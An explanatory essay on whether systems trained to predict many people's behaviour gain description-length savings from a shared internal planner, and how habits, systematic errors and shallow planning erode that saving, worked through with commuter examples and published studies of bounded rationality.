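# How human irrationality reduces the compression a shared planner offers when predicting many people

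## Planners, goals and the compression argument

A computer system that predicts what people do could store a separate record of how each person acts in each kind of situation. Or it could store one general procedure for working out good actions, along with what each person wants. The second arrangement takes far less space when there are many people, and some AI safety researchers treat savings of this kind as a reason to expect planning machinery to form inside systems trained only to predict. The saving is smaller for real people, who plan only a few steps ahead, repeat the same mistakes, and often act out of habit. A predictor built around a planner must therefore also store data on how each person departs from the plan, and it is not obvious how much of the saving remains.

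### The terms, on the way to work

A *policy* is the full rule by which a person acts. Among people who drive to work in the same city, each driver's policy gives a turn, or a probability for each possible turn, at every junction in the city, including junctions where she has never been. A *reward function*, or goal, scores situations and actions to represent what a person wants. A driver's reward function might subtract one point per minute of driving and five points per toll until she reaches her office.

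A *planner* is a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The route finder in a navigation app is close to a pure example. The user enters a destination and asks to avoid tolls, and the program works out which way to turn from anywhere on the map. A planner can also plan badly, as would a procedure that made a half-asleep driver's mistakes whatever the goal. In the formal literature, the planner includes all of a person's irrationality.

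Route finders work by *search*, choosing an action by examining its possible consequences several steps ahead. A complete search of a large road network is slow, so programs and people both use *heuristics*, quick rules of thumb that guide a search or replace it. For example, a driver might guide the search by preferring roads that reduce the straight-line distance to the office, or skip it by always taking the ring road after eight o'clock.

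People's reliance on such rules is a central theme of work on *bounded rationality*, the pursuit of goals with limited computation, memory and attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s because he wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one whose abilities resemble those of real organisms. One of his proposals was satisficing, in which a person considers options until one is good enough, then stops. A satisficing driver takes the first route she finds that gets her to work by nine, and may never learn of a better one.

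### Why a short program that predicts well is the better bet

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to state a model and then to state the observed behavior with the model's help. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain it with a sender and a receiver, a scheme that also applies to the commute. Alice has a log of every turn that the city's drivers took last year, and she wants to send it to Bob in as few bits as possible. Bob already has the map and knows who stood at which junction when. Alice first sends a model and then the *residual*, the bits still needed to record behavior that the model did not predict. A turn to which the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit, a nearly certain turn takes almost none, and a very unlikely turn takes many.

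Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. The minimum description length principle is a quantitative version, which selects the model that makes Alice's whole message shortest. If she sent the log itself as the model, it would reproduce last year exactly, but it would save nothing and have no entry for a driver who meets a closed road in January. A program much shorter than the log that still reproduces most of it is a better guide to next year. Fewer than 2^k programs are shorter than k bits, so very few short programs can match a long log by luck, and one that does match has probably captured a pattern that will continue.

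The more data there is to predict, the more detailed a model is worth sending. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that describing a given model takes a fixed number of bits, while correcting its errors takes a number that grows in proportion to the data. "Everybody takes the motorway" may give the shortest message for a week of trips, but over ten years, a long model that removes a small error from each trip can save more bits than it adds.

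### The argument for learned search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Outward behavior does not determine whether a system is an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap's designer did the searching, not the cap. A neural network could be an optimizer without anyone programming it to be one, because training might produce weights that carry out a search.

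Their compression argument gives one reason why training might do so. Some tasks call for a very complicated policy, and training procedures generally favor algorithms of low complexity. A search procedure is a compressed form of the policy it produces, since the network needs to encode only how to look for good actions, not the actions themselves. So, other things being equal, training favors search. For example, the list of correct turns through a long maze is long, but a general path-finding program is fairly short. Training that strongly favored short programs might therefore produce one that solves every maze, even if it had used only one maze. The argument does not apply to every task, since a few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a network trained on random noise has nothing to compress.

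According to the same paper, humans often act as optimizers, so a system that predicts them may need to contain something like a process of human judgment, and a system that can reason about optimization can probably use the same mechanism to optimize.

Combined with the remark, the compression argument extends to many people. To predict N commuters, a system could store N separate lists of rules ("left at the church, ring road if it rains"), with longer lists for people whose driving is more varied. Or it could store one *shared planner* and N goals. The system stores the planner only once, and the ten-thousandth driver adds little more than an office address and a few weights for tolls and traffic. An individual's *per-person data* is everything a predictor must store about that individual. If people followed the planner perfectly, the per-person data would consist only of *goal data*.

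Google Maps predicts routes in roughly this way. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learns a reward for each stretch of road from real users' trips, then uses an ordinary graph search to find the best path to any destination. The paper compares the size of a reward table with that of a table that stores the policy directly. With S road segments and A possible turns at each, the reward table needs on the order of S × A numbers, whatever the destination. The policy table needs on the order of S × S × A, because the right turn depends on where the driver is going. For a town with 1,000 segments and three turns at each, that is 3,000 numbers against three million. Engineers built the search into this system by hand, so its success shows that the format is compact, but not whether training would find it unaided. The system also leaves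 a large residual, since the worldwide model reproduced the driver's exact route in only about half of the test trips.

Hubinger and colleagues add a small formula that points the same way as the compression argument but counts effort instead of storage. Suppose a task has N different cases, each of which calls for its own policy. Training can apply a total of P bits of selection, and it must spend f(x) of them to find a model that does x bits of searching for itself when it runs. Each case then receives

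(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all. As N grows, the share that training can devote to any single case shrinks toward nothing, and x dominates. If the cases are commuters, a large city should favor search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is easy to see on the road: two neighbors who work in the same building do not need two unrelated policies.

That overlap also weakens the comparison with N separate lists, because a predictor need not store a rule such as "ring road after eight" ten thousand times. A *search-free predictor*, one model for all people that maps a situation and a person to an action without explicit search, could store each common rule once and record who follows it. This predictor is much harder for the shared planner to beat than the separate lists are.

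In *What's General-Purpose Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth (2022) gives a reason to expect planners that accept any goal, rather than planners with one goal built in. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can be divided into shorter routes through San Francisco or Sacramento, and one procedure can find all of them if it takes the start and end as inputs. Because search keeps generating smaller searches in this way, johnswentworth expects the reusable procedure to be the more compact one. Heuristics need not prevent this reuse, since many depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps a driver find a route to almost any address.

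Whether a predictor contains such a planner matters for safety, because a planner that can turn any goal into a competent plan would also work on a goal that nobody in the training data had. The same property might be useful. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, by johnswentworth, proposes finding the search process inside a trained model and writing the intended goal into it. One commenter on the post expects that the systems that matter will contain no such process, in which case the proposal cannot work.

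### Training is not explicit compression

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce its prediction error. It doesn't measure the length of the resulting program, so any preference for short programs is a side effect. johnswentworth argues that this side effect arises because a policy that needs few parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so it fills a larger part of the space of possible weights and training is more likely to land on it. Ivan Vendrov replied under the post that common training methods favor weights of small total size, which is different from favoring a short description. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had some mathematical hints that the two may be nearly equivalent.

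Vendrov makes another objection in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. Search uses less storage but more computation, and a network has a fixed amount of computation for each prediction. He thinks this limit, together with only weak pressure toward short descriptions, makes the compression argument much less convincing. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. They expect a penalty on description length to favor learned search and a penalty on running time to disfavor it. They also note that gradient descent may fail to reach a planner, because it moves by small improvements and a partial planner may predict no better than none.

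An experiment by Shaw and colleagues bears on whether training can reach a short program that exists. The task was parity, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones. They first wrote a solution into a network by hand. By their measure, its weights took about 870 bits to describe, and it was always right on strings longer than those in the training data. They then trained the same kind of network from random weights, with description length included in the quantity being minimized. That network also fitted the training data perfectly, but it took about 2.8 million bits and got only 60 percent of the longer strings right, where guessing gets about 50. Training missed the short program even though the training objective favored short programs, and a planner is much more complicated than parity.

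Evidence from simpler choices is more favorable to the compression argument. Marty and colleagues trained networks on images of digits that could also be identified by a color or a small watermark. As the amount of data increased, the networks came to rely on different clues in much the same order as an ideal compressor would. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, found correlations above 0.9 between a compression measure computed from the training run alone and how much worse an image classifier does on new pictures. They also note that researchers still dispute whether Occam-style reasoning holds for networks with far more parameters than they need. Choosing between a color and a shape is much simpler than assembling a search algorithm, so the compression argument is best read as describing a tendency that may be weak for planners.

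### Where commuters leave the plan

Even with perfect compression, the many-person argument depends on people doing what a planner would do with their goals. Drivers usually do not take the fastest route. *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* (Zhu and Levinson, 2015) used GPS devices in volunteers' cars around Minneapolis and St. Paul to compare each trip with the fastest route available. Only 13.5 percent of commutes matched it completely, against about 34 percent of all trips, many of which were too short to offer a real choice. Yet in almost 90 percent of cases the driver lost less than five minutes. A planner that minimized time would therefore predict arrival times rather well, but it would be rather bad at predicting the turns, which Alice has to send.

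Some of these drivers may have wanted something other than speed, such as a coffee on the way or a stop at a school. Those wants would belong in their goal data, though a formal proof shows that behavior alone cannot determine how much of a departure reflects goals and how much is error. But three kinds of departure are hard to explain by goals alone.

First, people may plan shallowly, looking only a few steps ahead. Simon observed that solving chess completely would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and he doubted that everyday problems are any easier to solve. A driver, for example, may compare the next two junctions and plan the rest of the trip later.

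People also make systematic errors, which tend in the same direction and so do not cancel out as random errors would. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) discusses an example, the London Underground map, which shows how stations connect but distorts how far apart they are. The paper cites a calculation that the correlation between distances on the map and real distances is 0.22. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 meters apart, yet many travelers still pay to ride between them.

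Habit, a stored response that a familiar situation triggers without fresh deliberation, also leads people away from the choices a planner would predict. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. Larcom and colleagues studied commuters who had made exactly the same trip on all ten working days before the strike. A week after service returned to normal, those whom the strike had forced off their usual route were more likely than the others to be taking a different one. The difference was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers identified the affected commuters (they trust the higher figure more). The new routes had been available before the strike, so a planner that knew the goals of the commuters who switched would have predicted those routes and been wrong every morning until they changed.

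A predictor that uses a shared planner must therefore store each person's goal data and also their *bias data*, which record how that person departs from what the planner would do with their goal. Anything the bias data miss goes into the residual and takes up bits again on every trip. We still have to work out whether one planner with N goals and N sets of bias data is a shorter description than a search-free predictor of the same N people.

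## What human error costs in bits

Alice's message to Bob is a *two-part code*, made up of a model followed by whatever the model got wrong. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. The code measures goals, biases and mispredicted turns in bits. Recording an event that the model gave probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, so Alice can compare the bits needed to correct a wrong prediction with the bits needed to send the data that would have prevented it.

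### A planner against separate tables

Write L(x) for the number of bits needed to state x, and P for the shared planner. For N people, the planner code has length

L(P) + sum over people of [L(goal) + L(bias)] + residual

where L(goal) and L(bias) are the sizes of one person's goal data and bias data. The table code stores a separate list of rules for each person:

sum over people of L(rules) + residual

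If the two codes predict equally well, their residuals are the same size and drop out of the comparison. Dividing the rest by N gives an allowance, the amount of bias data that the average person can need before the tables become the shorter message:

L(rules) − L(goal) − L(P)/N

Adding people shrinks only the last term. In a very large city, the planner adds almost no bits per driver, so compression depends on whether a driver's goal and bias data together are shorter than her own table.

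In a made-up example that illustrates the formula, 1,000 drivers each face 200 recurring situations, such as a particular junction at a particular time of day. Each situation allows four actions (left, right, straight on, or turn back), so recording a driver's choice takes 2 bits. A full table for one driver therefore takes 400 bits, and all 1,000 tables take 400,000. If the planner takes 20,000 bits and each goal takes 20, enough to pick out one address among about a million, the planner and all the goals together take 40,000 bits. Each driver's share of the planner is 20 bits, so the allowance for bias data is 400 − 20 − 20 = 360 bits per driver.

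Now suppose that a driver departs from the plan in a fraction f of her situations, always in the same way. The bias data have to state which situations these are and which of the other three actions she takes there. That costs about

200 × [H(f) + f·log2 3]

bits, where H(f) = −f·log2 f − (1 − f)·log2(1 − f) is the *binary entropy*, the average number of bits needed to say whether a given situation is an exception. The last column below gives the smallest number of drivers for which the planner code is shorter than the tables.

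| Fraction of situations that are exceptions | Bias data per driver (bits) | Whole message for 1,000 drivers (bits) | Drivers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 125.5 | 165,500 | 79 |
| 0.3 | 271.4 | 311,400 | 185 |
| 0.5 | 358.5 | 398,500 | 931 |

With 1,000 drivers, the shared planner saves bits until about 101 of the 200 situations are exceptions, where the two codes break even. The early exceptions reduce the saving fastest. The first 20 add 125 bits per driver, which uses up a third of the saving even though the driver still follows the plan 90 percent of the time. Going from 80 exceptions to 100 adds fewer than 40 bits, because each exception takes fewer bits to locate when exceptions are common.

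Adding drivers raises the break-even point only slightly, to about 58 percent exceptions even with an unlimited number of drivers. The possible loss is small too. If the planner did no better than picking a turn at random, three quarters of the situations would be exceptions, and the list of exceptions would take 400 bits, the same as the table. The planner code would then be 40 bits per driver longer than the table.

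Both sides of this example use wasteful encodings. A driver who hates turning left across traffic may depart from the plan in 60 situations, and one short rule could replace the whole list. Spending 2 bits per situation on the table ignores any pattern in her behavior, though a rule such as "ring road after eight" might fill 40 entries. Grünwald warns in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and that for small amounts of data the choice of code can decide the result. The formula therefore carries over to real people, although the figure of 360 bits does not.

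There is some evidence that different people's rules of thumb share parts. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, asked how few simple rules could account for people's choices between lotteries, using a library of eight one-sentence rules. One picks the lottery with the better most likely payoff. The clearest result came from a dataset of 686 people. Two of the rules, always picking the left option and always picking the right one, are so permissive that they give a high score to almost any behavior. Two further rules achieved 71 percent of the full library's improvement over that baseline, measured on people whose choices weren't used to select the rules. The improvement was small, though, averaging 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. A table code could save some bits by storing common rules once, but this result doesn't suggest that a handful of rules would replace the tables.

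### Slips, shared mistakes and personal quirks

The exceptions in the table above are stable and differ from driver to driver. Other errors have quite different prices.

Suppose that Alice's log covers ten passes through each situation, or 2,000 turns per driver, and that on 10 percent of turns the driver's attention wanders and she takes one of the other three actions at random. Even a predictor given her intended action on every turn would need H(0.1) + 0.1·log2 3 = 0.63 bits per turn to record what she did, or 1,255 bits in all. No model can avoid these bits, so the slips lengthen the planner code and the table code equally. With 10 percent stable exceptions as well, the planner code takes about 1,420 bits per driver and the table code 1,655. The difference is 234.5 bits, the same as without the slips, so the slips give no reason to switch codes. The saving drops from 59 percent of the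 message to 14 percent only because both messages are longer.

Slips can even increase the planner's advantage over a table, if people slip mostly when the choice matters little. In a *Boltzmann model*, better actions are exponentially more likely, so a driver often takes the slower of two routes when they differ by ten seconds but rarely when they differ by ten minutes. A planner that scores the routes can derive the slip rate in every situation from one number per driver. A table has to store each rate separately or it will fit the driver's behavior less well.

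When everybody makes the same mistake, Alice needs to describe it only once. If all 1,000 drivers shared the same 60 exceptions, one list would add 271 bits to the message, while 1,000 separate lists would add 271,000. The mistake in effect becomes part of the planner, and the drivers' bias data stay empty. If only half the drivers make the mistake, Alice still describes it once, then adds one bit per driver to say who makes it.

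The remaining errors are stable and personal, and these use up the allowance. Two cities whose drivers leave the fastest route equally often could therefore give opposite results. The planner keeps nearly all of its lead in a city where drivers leave the route because their attention wanders or because they all use the same misleading map, but it may fall behind in a city where each driver has different, lasting quirks.

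### When a bias is worth storing

Alice can always leave a bias out of the model and encode its effects in the residual. Suppose a driver meets each of 200 situations ten times, and in 20 of them she takes the same wrong turn every time. Listing those exceptions once in the model takes 125.5 bits. If the model records only that she leaves the plan 10 percent of the time, the residual takes 1,255 bits, the same as if her errors were random, because Bob still can't know which turns to expect.

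A single exception is worth storing if it happens at least twice. Storing it takes 9.2 bits, enough to name one situation out of 200 and one action out of three. Under a model that assigns probability 0.9 to the planned turn, a particular wrong turn takes 4.9 bits to record and the planned one takes 0.15, so each occurrence of an unstored exception wastes almost 4.8 bits. Two occurrences waste about 9.5 bits, slightly more than storing the exception takes.

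Many biases are tendencies, though. A driver may miss his exit on some days and not on others, so the model has to store a probability. According to Grünwald, each fitted number takes about half of log2 n bits for n observations, plus a small constant. This is because n observations fix a frequency only to within about 1/√n, which leaves about √n values to distinguish, and specifying one of them takes log2 √n bits. For ten passes this comes to 1.7 bits, leaving out the constant. Grünwald and Roos's exact formula for a single yes-or-no probability gives 2.2 bits.

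A model might expect a driver to leave the plan 10% of the time at every junction, when at one junction he leaves it 30% of the time. Over ten passes, giving that junction its own rate would shorten the residual by 2.2 bits. That is just enough to store the rate, but identifying the junction takes another 7.6 bits. If he left the plan there 70% of the time, the residual would shrink by 14.9 bits and the bias would be worth storing. After a hundred passes, the weaker bias would be worth storing too, because the saving would be ten times larger and storing the bias would take less than two extra bits. A compact predictor should therefore store detailed biases only for people it has observed often, and treat other people's biases as noise.

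The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the same choice in *Real Patterns* (1991), using a rectangle of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some dots flipped at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender can instead send "bars, with the following exceptions" and list the flipped dots, which reproduces the picture exactly. By the entropy formula, the list takes about 730 bits if a quarter of the dots are flipped, and it saves nothing if half are. The sender can also send just "bars, with 25 percent noise", which is very short and is enough for a receiver who doesn't care which dots are wrong. Alice has to send the exceptions too, because Bob needs every turn.

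Dennett then imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones bets on the bars and expects a high error rate. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones calls noise, so he uses a more complicated description and expects only 5 percent errors. Both make money, and Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them has the real pattern. Once the amount of data is fixed, though, we can use a two-part code to choose between them. If Jones's error rate is 25 percent, Brown's extra pattern saves about 470 bits over 900 dots, and it belongs in the model if it takes fewer bits than that to state. The bit count leaves out computing effort, and Jones's pattern is so easy to compute that he can place more bets than Brown.

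Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for the way people predict each other from beliefs and desires. He thinks it works very well but still leaves a lot of behavior unpredicted. In chess, he writes, it can usually rule out only about ninety percent of the legal moves. In a position with thirty legal moves, that reduces the bits needed to record the next one from 4.9 to 1.6, so about a third of the bits remain even for a player whose goal is perfectly clear. He also argues that two observers could attribute different beliefs and desires to the same woman, each treating different actions as noise, and predict her equally well over the long run. One wrongly expects her to order the steak, the other is wrong about something else, and nothing further settles which of them has described her real beliefs. In the terms used here, the observers have divided one person's data into goal and bias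 in two different ways, and neither division predicts better.

### Goals against reflexes in a small grid

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation and ran it. A triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four colored balloons, and a program compares two descriptions of its path. The reflex-based description, the "device", gives an action for each of the 24 combinations of the triangle's last move and what is directly in front of it. The goal-based description, the "agent", names a balloon, works out the best steps toward it, and assumes the triangle takes a best step with some fixed probability and otherwise does something else.

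The program doesn't know that probability in advance, so it averages over all possible values. Where there is always a single best step, the average gives a path of T steps with k departures and A possible actions a length of

log2(T + 1) + log2 C(T, k) + k·log2(A − 1)

bits, where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. This is the exceptions list again. The three terms state how many departures there were, where they came, and which wrong action the triangle took each time. With 200 steps, 20 departures and four actions the formula gives 130 bits, a little more than the 125.5 above because it includes the number of exceptions.

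Below are the lengths that Orseau and colleagues found for several paths, converted to bits from the natural-logarithm units they used.

| Path | Reflex-based (bits) | Goal-based (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Turning at each wall | 29 | 66 |
| Straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To a balloon by a poor route | 121 | 104 |
| Random actions | 204 | 208 |

The poor route is the closest to human behavior. The triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the goal-based description was still 17 bits shorter than the reflex-based one, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reflexes explained the path even less well. For the random path, both descriptions were slightly longer than the 200 bits needed to list its 100 actions. This agrees with the earlier point that noise lengthens rival codes by about the same amount.

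Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Describing it with a single fixed goal took 133 bits, compared with 93 for describing it as reflexes. When Orseau and colleagues let the goal-based description switch goals along the way, adding a few bits for each switch, the total fell to 44 bits. The apparent long series of errors was a single change of goal, which took few bits to describe once the code could express it. The same must hold for data on people's biases. Listing each exception separately gives an upper limit on the bits needed to describe a bias, and a code that can express the bias directly could need far fewer.

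These comparisons favor planning more than Alice's would. They don't count the bits needed to describe the map and the route-finding procedure, which amounts to setting L(P)/N to zero in the break-even formula, as if the city had unlimited drivers. Orseau and colleagues suggest a handicap for one version of the method to compensate. On the other hand, the only bias data the goal-based description can hold is an overall error rate, so a mistake that the triangle repeats ten times takes ten times as many bits to encode as a single mistake. The tests were also small, with four possible goals, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they used only small grids.

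### A shared predictor with no planner in it

Separate tables are a weaker opponent than the search-free predictor, which, like the planner, stores common knowledge only once. If S is the part that it shares among everyone, its code has length

L(S) + sum over people of L(per-person data) + residual

This predictor can use the same per-person data as the planner (an office address and a list of exceptions) and predict a turn directly. The per-person terms then cancel, and the planner code is shorter by L(S) − L(P).

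This difference does not grow with the number of people, unlike the planner's lead over separate tables. Suppose the search-free part takes 200,000 bits and the planner takes 20,000. The planner then saves 180,000 bits in total, which is 180 bits per driver in a city of 1,000 drivers but less than a fifth of a bit per driver in a city of a million. In the larger city, a difference of one bit in the data for each person would outweigh that saving, and either method could have the shorter per-person data. For example, a search-free predictor might record "likes the river road" as one short entry, while a planner that minimizes time would need an unusual goal or a string of exceptions. The many-person argument for the planner therefore rests on the comparison with separate tables.

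How much longer S has to be than P depends on the task. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contains a network that plays at a high level even without search. Orseau and colleagues use it as an example of a system that is very easy to describe by its goal, winning the game, but laborious to describe as a mechanism, because the mechanism is a huge list of weights. The length of such a list is hard to measure because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a two-part code for a neural network depends on how precisely the weights are written down, and two-part codes are generally not the shortest available.

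Some theorems compare the size of a task's rules with the size of its solution. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, describe a puzzle whose state is a string of zeros and ones. Each move flips two digits, and the only reward comes when all of them are zero. A small circuit of fixed depth can represent the rules. But the value of a position, the reward still obtainable from it, depends on whether the number of ones is even, and a circuit of fixed depth needs exponentially many parts to compute that. This difference does not by itself favor a planner, which could store the rules and compute the rest, because a search-free predictor of a good player needs only the moves. Those are easy to predict here, since a good player can flip any two ones.

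Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, examine the moves themselves and find that the best policy is sometimes harder to represent than the rules, but not always. They build one family of tasks around 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of finding true-or-false settings that satisfy a long list of constraints. In these tasks, the rules fit into a small network with a fixed number of layers, but the best policy does not, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty. In another family, built around computing the output of a logic circuit, the rules and the best policy both fit, and only the values are too complex. A planner would have a large advantage in the first family and perhaps none in the second.

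Computing time also matters, as in Vendrov's objection that search saves storage by using more computation. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on a row of cells that repeatedly updates by a simple rule. They trained some networks to predict the state many steps later directly and others to write out the states in between. When computation was scarce, the direct networks gave the shorter total description. They learned more and more about the shapes that travel along the row and what happens when these collide, which made the models themselves longer. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter description, and its length dropped sharply, probably because they had found the simple rule and were just running it. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual. With natural data and realistic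 amounts of computation, they expect more computing to reveal more structure to store rather than a short program that generates the data.

The step-by-step networks resemble a planner in that both store a short procedure and run it for a long time. However, a commuter does not follow a plan for nearly as many steps as the row of cells can follow its rule. The theorems about hard tasks also call for caution because they concern the best possible policy. A predictor of people needs only the policy that people actually follow, which does not involve solving large 3-SAT problems. The less people plan, the less a search-free predictor has to store in place of planning.

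## Shallow planning as a setting for each person

A driver who looks only two junctions ahead will sometimes leave the best route. If she does so in 60 of her 200 situations, listing the exceptions takes 271 bits. But all 60 have the same cause. If the shared planner is a search that can stop early, a predictor can run it for two steps and reproduce her wrong turns. The predictor can then replace the list with her search depth, and specifying one depth out of eight takes 3 bits.

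The planner becomes a little longer because it needs a rule for scoring the places where a search stops. A complete search does not need this rule because it ends at the office. A driver who plans only two junctions ahead must still choose one of the roads the search reached, perhaps the one that points toward the office. If everybody uses the same rule, Alice sends it once.

### Inferring how long somebody searched

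Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, turn this idea into a method of prediction. They call the length of a search its budget. In their model, a person facing a choice first draws a budget from a distribution of their own, which may favor short searches for one person and long ones for another. The shared search then runs for that many steps toward the person's goal and gives a probability for each action. An observer sees the action but not the budget, so the predictor adds up the answers for all possible budgets, weighting each by how often this person uses it:

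P(action) = sum over budgets b of P(b | person) × P(action | situation, goal, b)

Fitting the model means adjusting the goal and the budget distributions together until the observed actions are as probable as possible.

Jacob and colleagues avoid running a separate search for every budget in the sum by using *anytime algorithms*, which can stop after any step and still give an answer. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a search of 20 steps also produces the answers for budgets 1 to 19. Computing the whole sum therefore takes no longer than computing its last term.

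For example, suppose that turning right saves a driver five minutes at each of two junctions. At the first junction, left looks better until the third step of the search. At the second, right looks better from the first step. The driver searches for one, two or three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then takes the road that looks better 90 percent of the time. At the first junction, she turns right with probability

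0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

and at the second with probability 0.9. A Boltzmann model looks only at how much better one action is than another. The difference is five minutes at both junctions, so it must give the same probability at both, however hard the better road was to find. If she meets the junctions equally often, its best single figure is 0.58, and recording her turns takes 0.98 bits each. The budget model needs 0.65. Over 100 turns it saves about 33 bits, and its one additional fitted number takes only about 3.3 bits to store.

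Ignoring the difficulty of search can also distort the goal data. Jacob and colleagues describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one but heads for the blue star when the path to the orange one is hard to find, even if that path hasn't become longer. If we assume the agent plans perfectly, no fixed preference between the stars explains all of its paths, but a limit on how far it looks ahead does.

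### Mazes, colors and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in each. The fitted rival is a Boltzmann model in the first two tasks and, in chess, a different adjustment to the search.

| Task | No search | Fixed search | Fitted rival | Fitted budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze agents | 5 | 16 | 20 | 44 |
| Color descriptions, players grouped by skill | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
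| Human chess moves, players grouped by rating | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.77 | 44.17 |

The large gain in the mazes is the least informative about people because the five agents were programs that used exactly the procedure the budget model assumes. Each searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead for one of five exits. The test shows that the fitting method works when its assumptions are true. The method recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model did not significantly distinguish an agent that looked one step ahead from one that looked twenty. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to poor estimates of what each exit was worth to the agents. The agents also chose partly at random, so no model could have predicted every move.

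In the color task, a speaker describes one of three colors so that a listener can pick it out, and the model has to identify the color the speaker meant. Here the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with no budget calls a purple patch "purple", while one who thinks about the listener may call it "blue" because another patch is also purple. In data from 948 games, budgets improved accuracy by almost nothing. When the researchers grouped the rounds by difficulty instead of skill, the budget model was slightly less accurate than the Boltzmann model, at 82.7 percent against 83.5. Every version of the model received all three colors as input, which was enough to interpret most descriptions.

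For chess, Jacob and colleagues trained a small neural network on about six million moves from the website Lichess. On its own, the network matched the move a person played 42.06 percent of the time. They then used it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which adds positions one at a time to a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. A fixed search of 100 positions raised the accuracy to 43.64 percent, and fitting the search budgets raised it to 44.17 percent. The rival model instead fitted how closely the search followed the network's first suggestions.

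Replacing a fixed search with fitted budgets gave about 64 more correct predictions on the roughly 12,000 test moves. An accuracy near 44 percent has a standard error of about 0.45 points on a sample of that size, almost as large as the gain, although comparing two models on the same moves is more precise than this figure suggests. The fitted budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, which is better evidence that they measure something real. But Jacob and colleagues fitted one distribution to each group of players, so the result does not show how much an individual's own budget would add. The network was also small, and a larger one might have captured the same regularities without searching.

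### Measuring how far people look ahead

Laboratory studies have fitted search models to one person at a time. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search completely.

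Their model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with a gap. It explores the most promising continuation, discards moves that score much worse than the best one, and stops with a fixed probability after each round of search. It also overlooks some patterns at random and occasionally makes a random move. Ten numbers describe each player, and planning depth depends mainly on one, the stopping probability.

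Forty people played one another without a time limit. With settings fitted to part of each person's play, the model predicted 40.8 percent of that person's other moves. Each person contributed about 137 moves. By the rule that each fitted number takes half of log2 n bits, where n is the number of moves, ten settings take about 36 bits, ignoring constants. Sending seven opening moves without a model would take about the same number of bits, since each move could go on almost any of 36 squares. Another 40 people played against computers and then chose between pairs of moves in positions selected for their difficulty. With settings fitted to the games, the model predicted 58.6 percent of these choices, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so each player's settings carried over to the new task, though weakly.

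Van Opheusden and colleagues compared the model with 22 alternatives and concluded that it needed the tree search, the pattern scores and the oversights. In one position, the move that looked best without search lost the game, while another led to a draw through a forced sequence of ten moves.

The fitted depths were mostly between four and six moves. In a separate experiment, 30 people played five sessions, and their depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings rose by about 90 points. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer oversights for 46. A predictor that stored a beginner's settings would therefore have to update them as the beginner practiced.

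The estimated planning depths depend on the rule the model uses to stop searching. A model that stops at random often keeps searching after the decision is settled, and van Opheusden and colleagues got smaller depths from a version that stops once more search is unlikely to change the move. The choices alone could not determine the threshold for stopping. Alice can still use whichever version gives the shorter message, but this ambiguity makes "this player plans five moves ahead" a doubtful description.

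### Stopping at a loss

People also stop searching some branches earlier than others. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) taught 46 volunteers a map of six locations, with two possible moves from each. The volunteers then had to plan sequences of two to eight moves that earned as much money as possible. Some moves carried a large loss, and for two of the three groups, the best sequence sometimes included one of these moves because it led to a larger gain.

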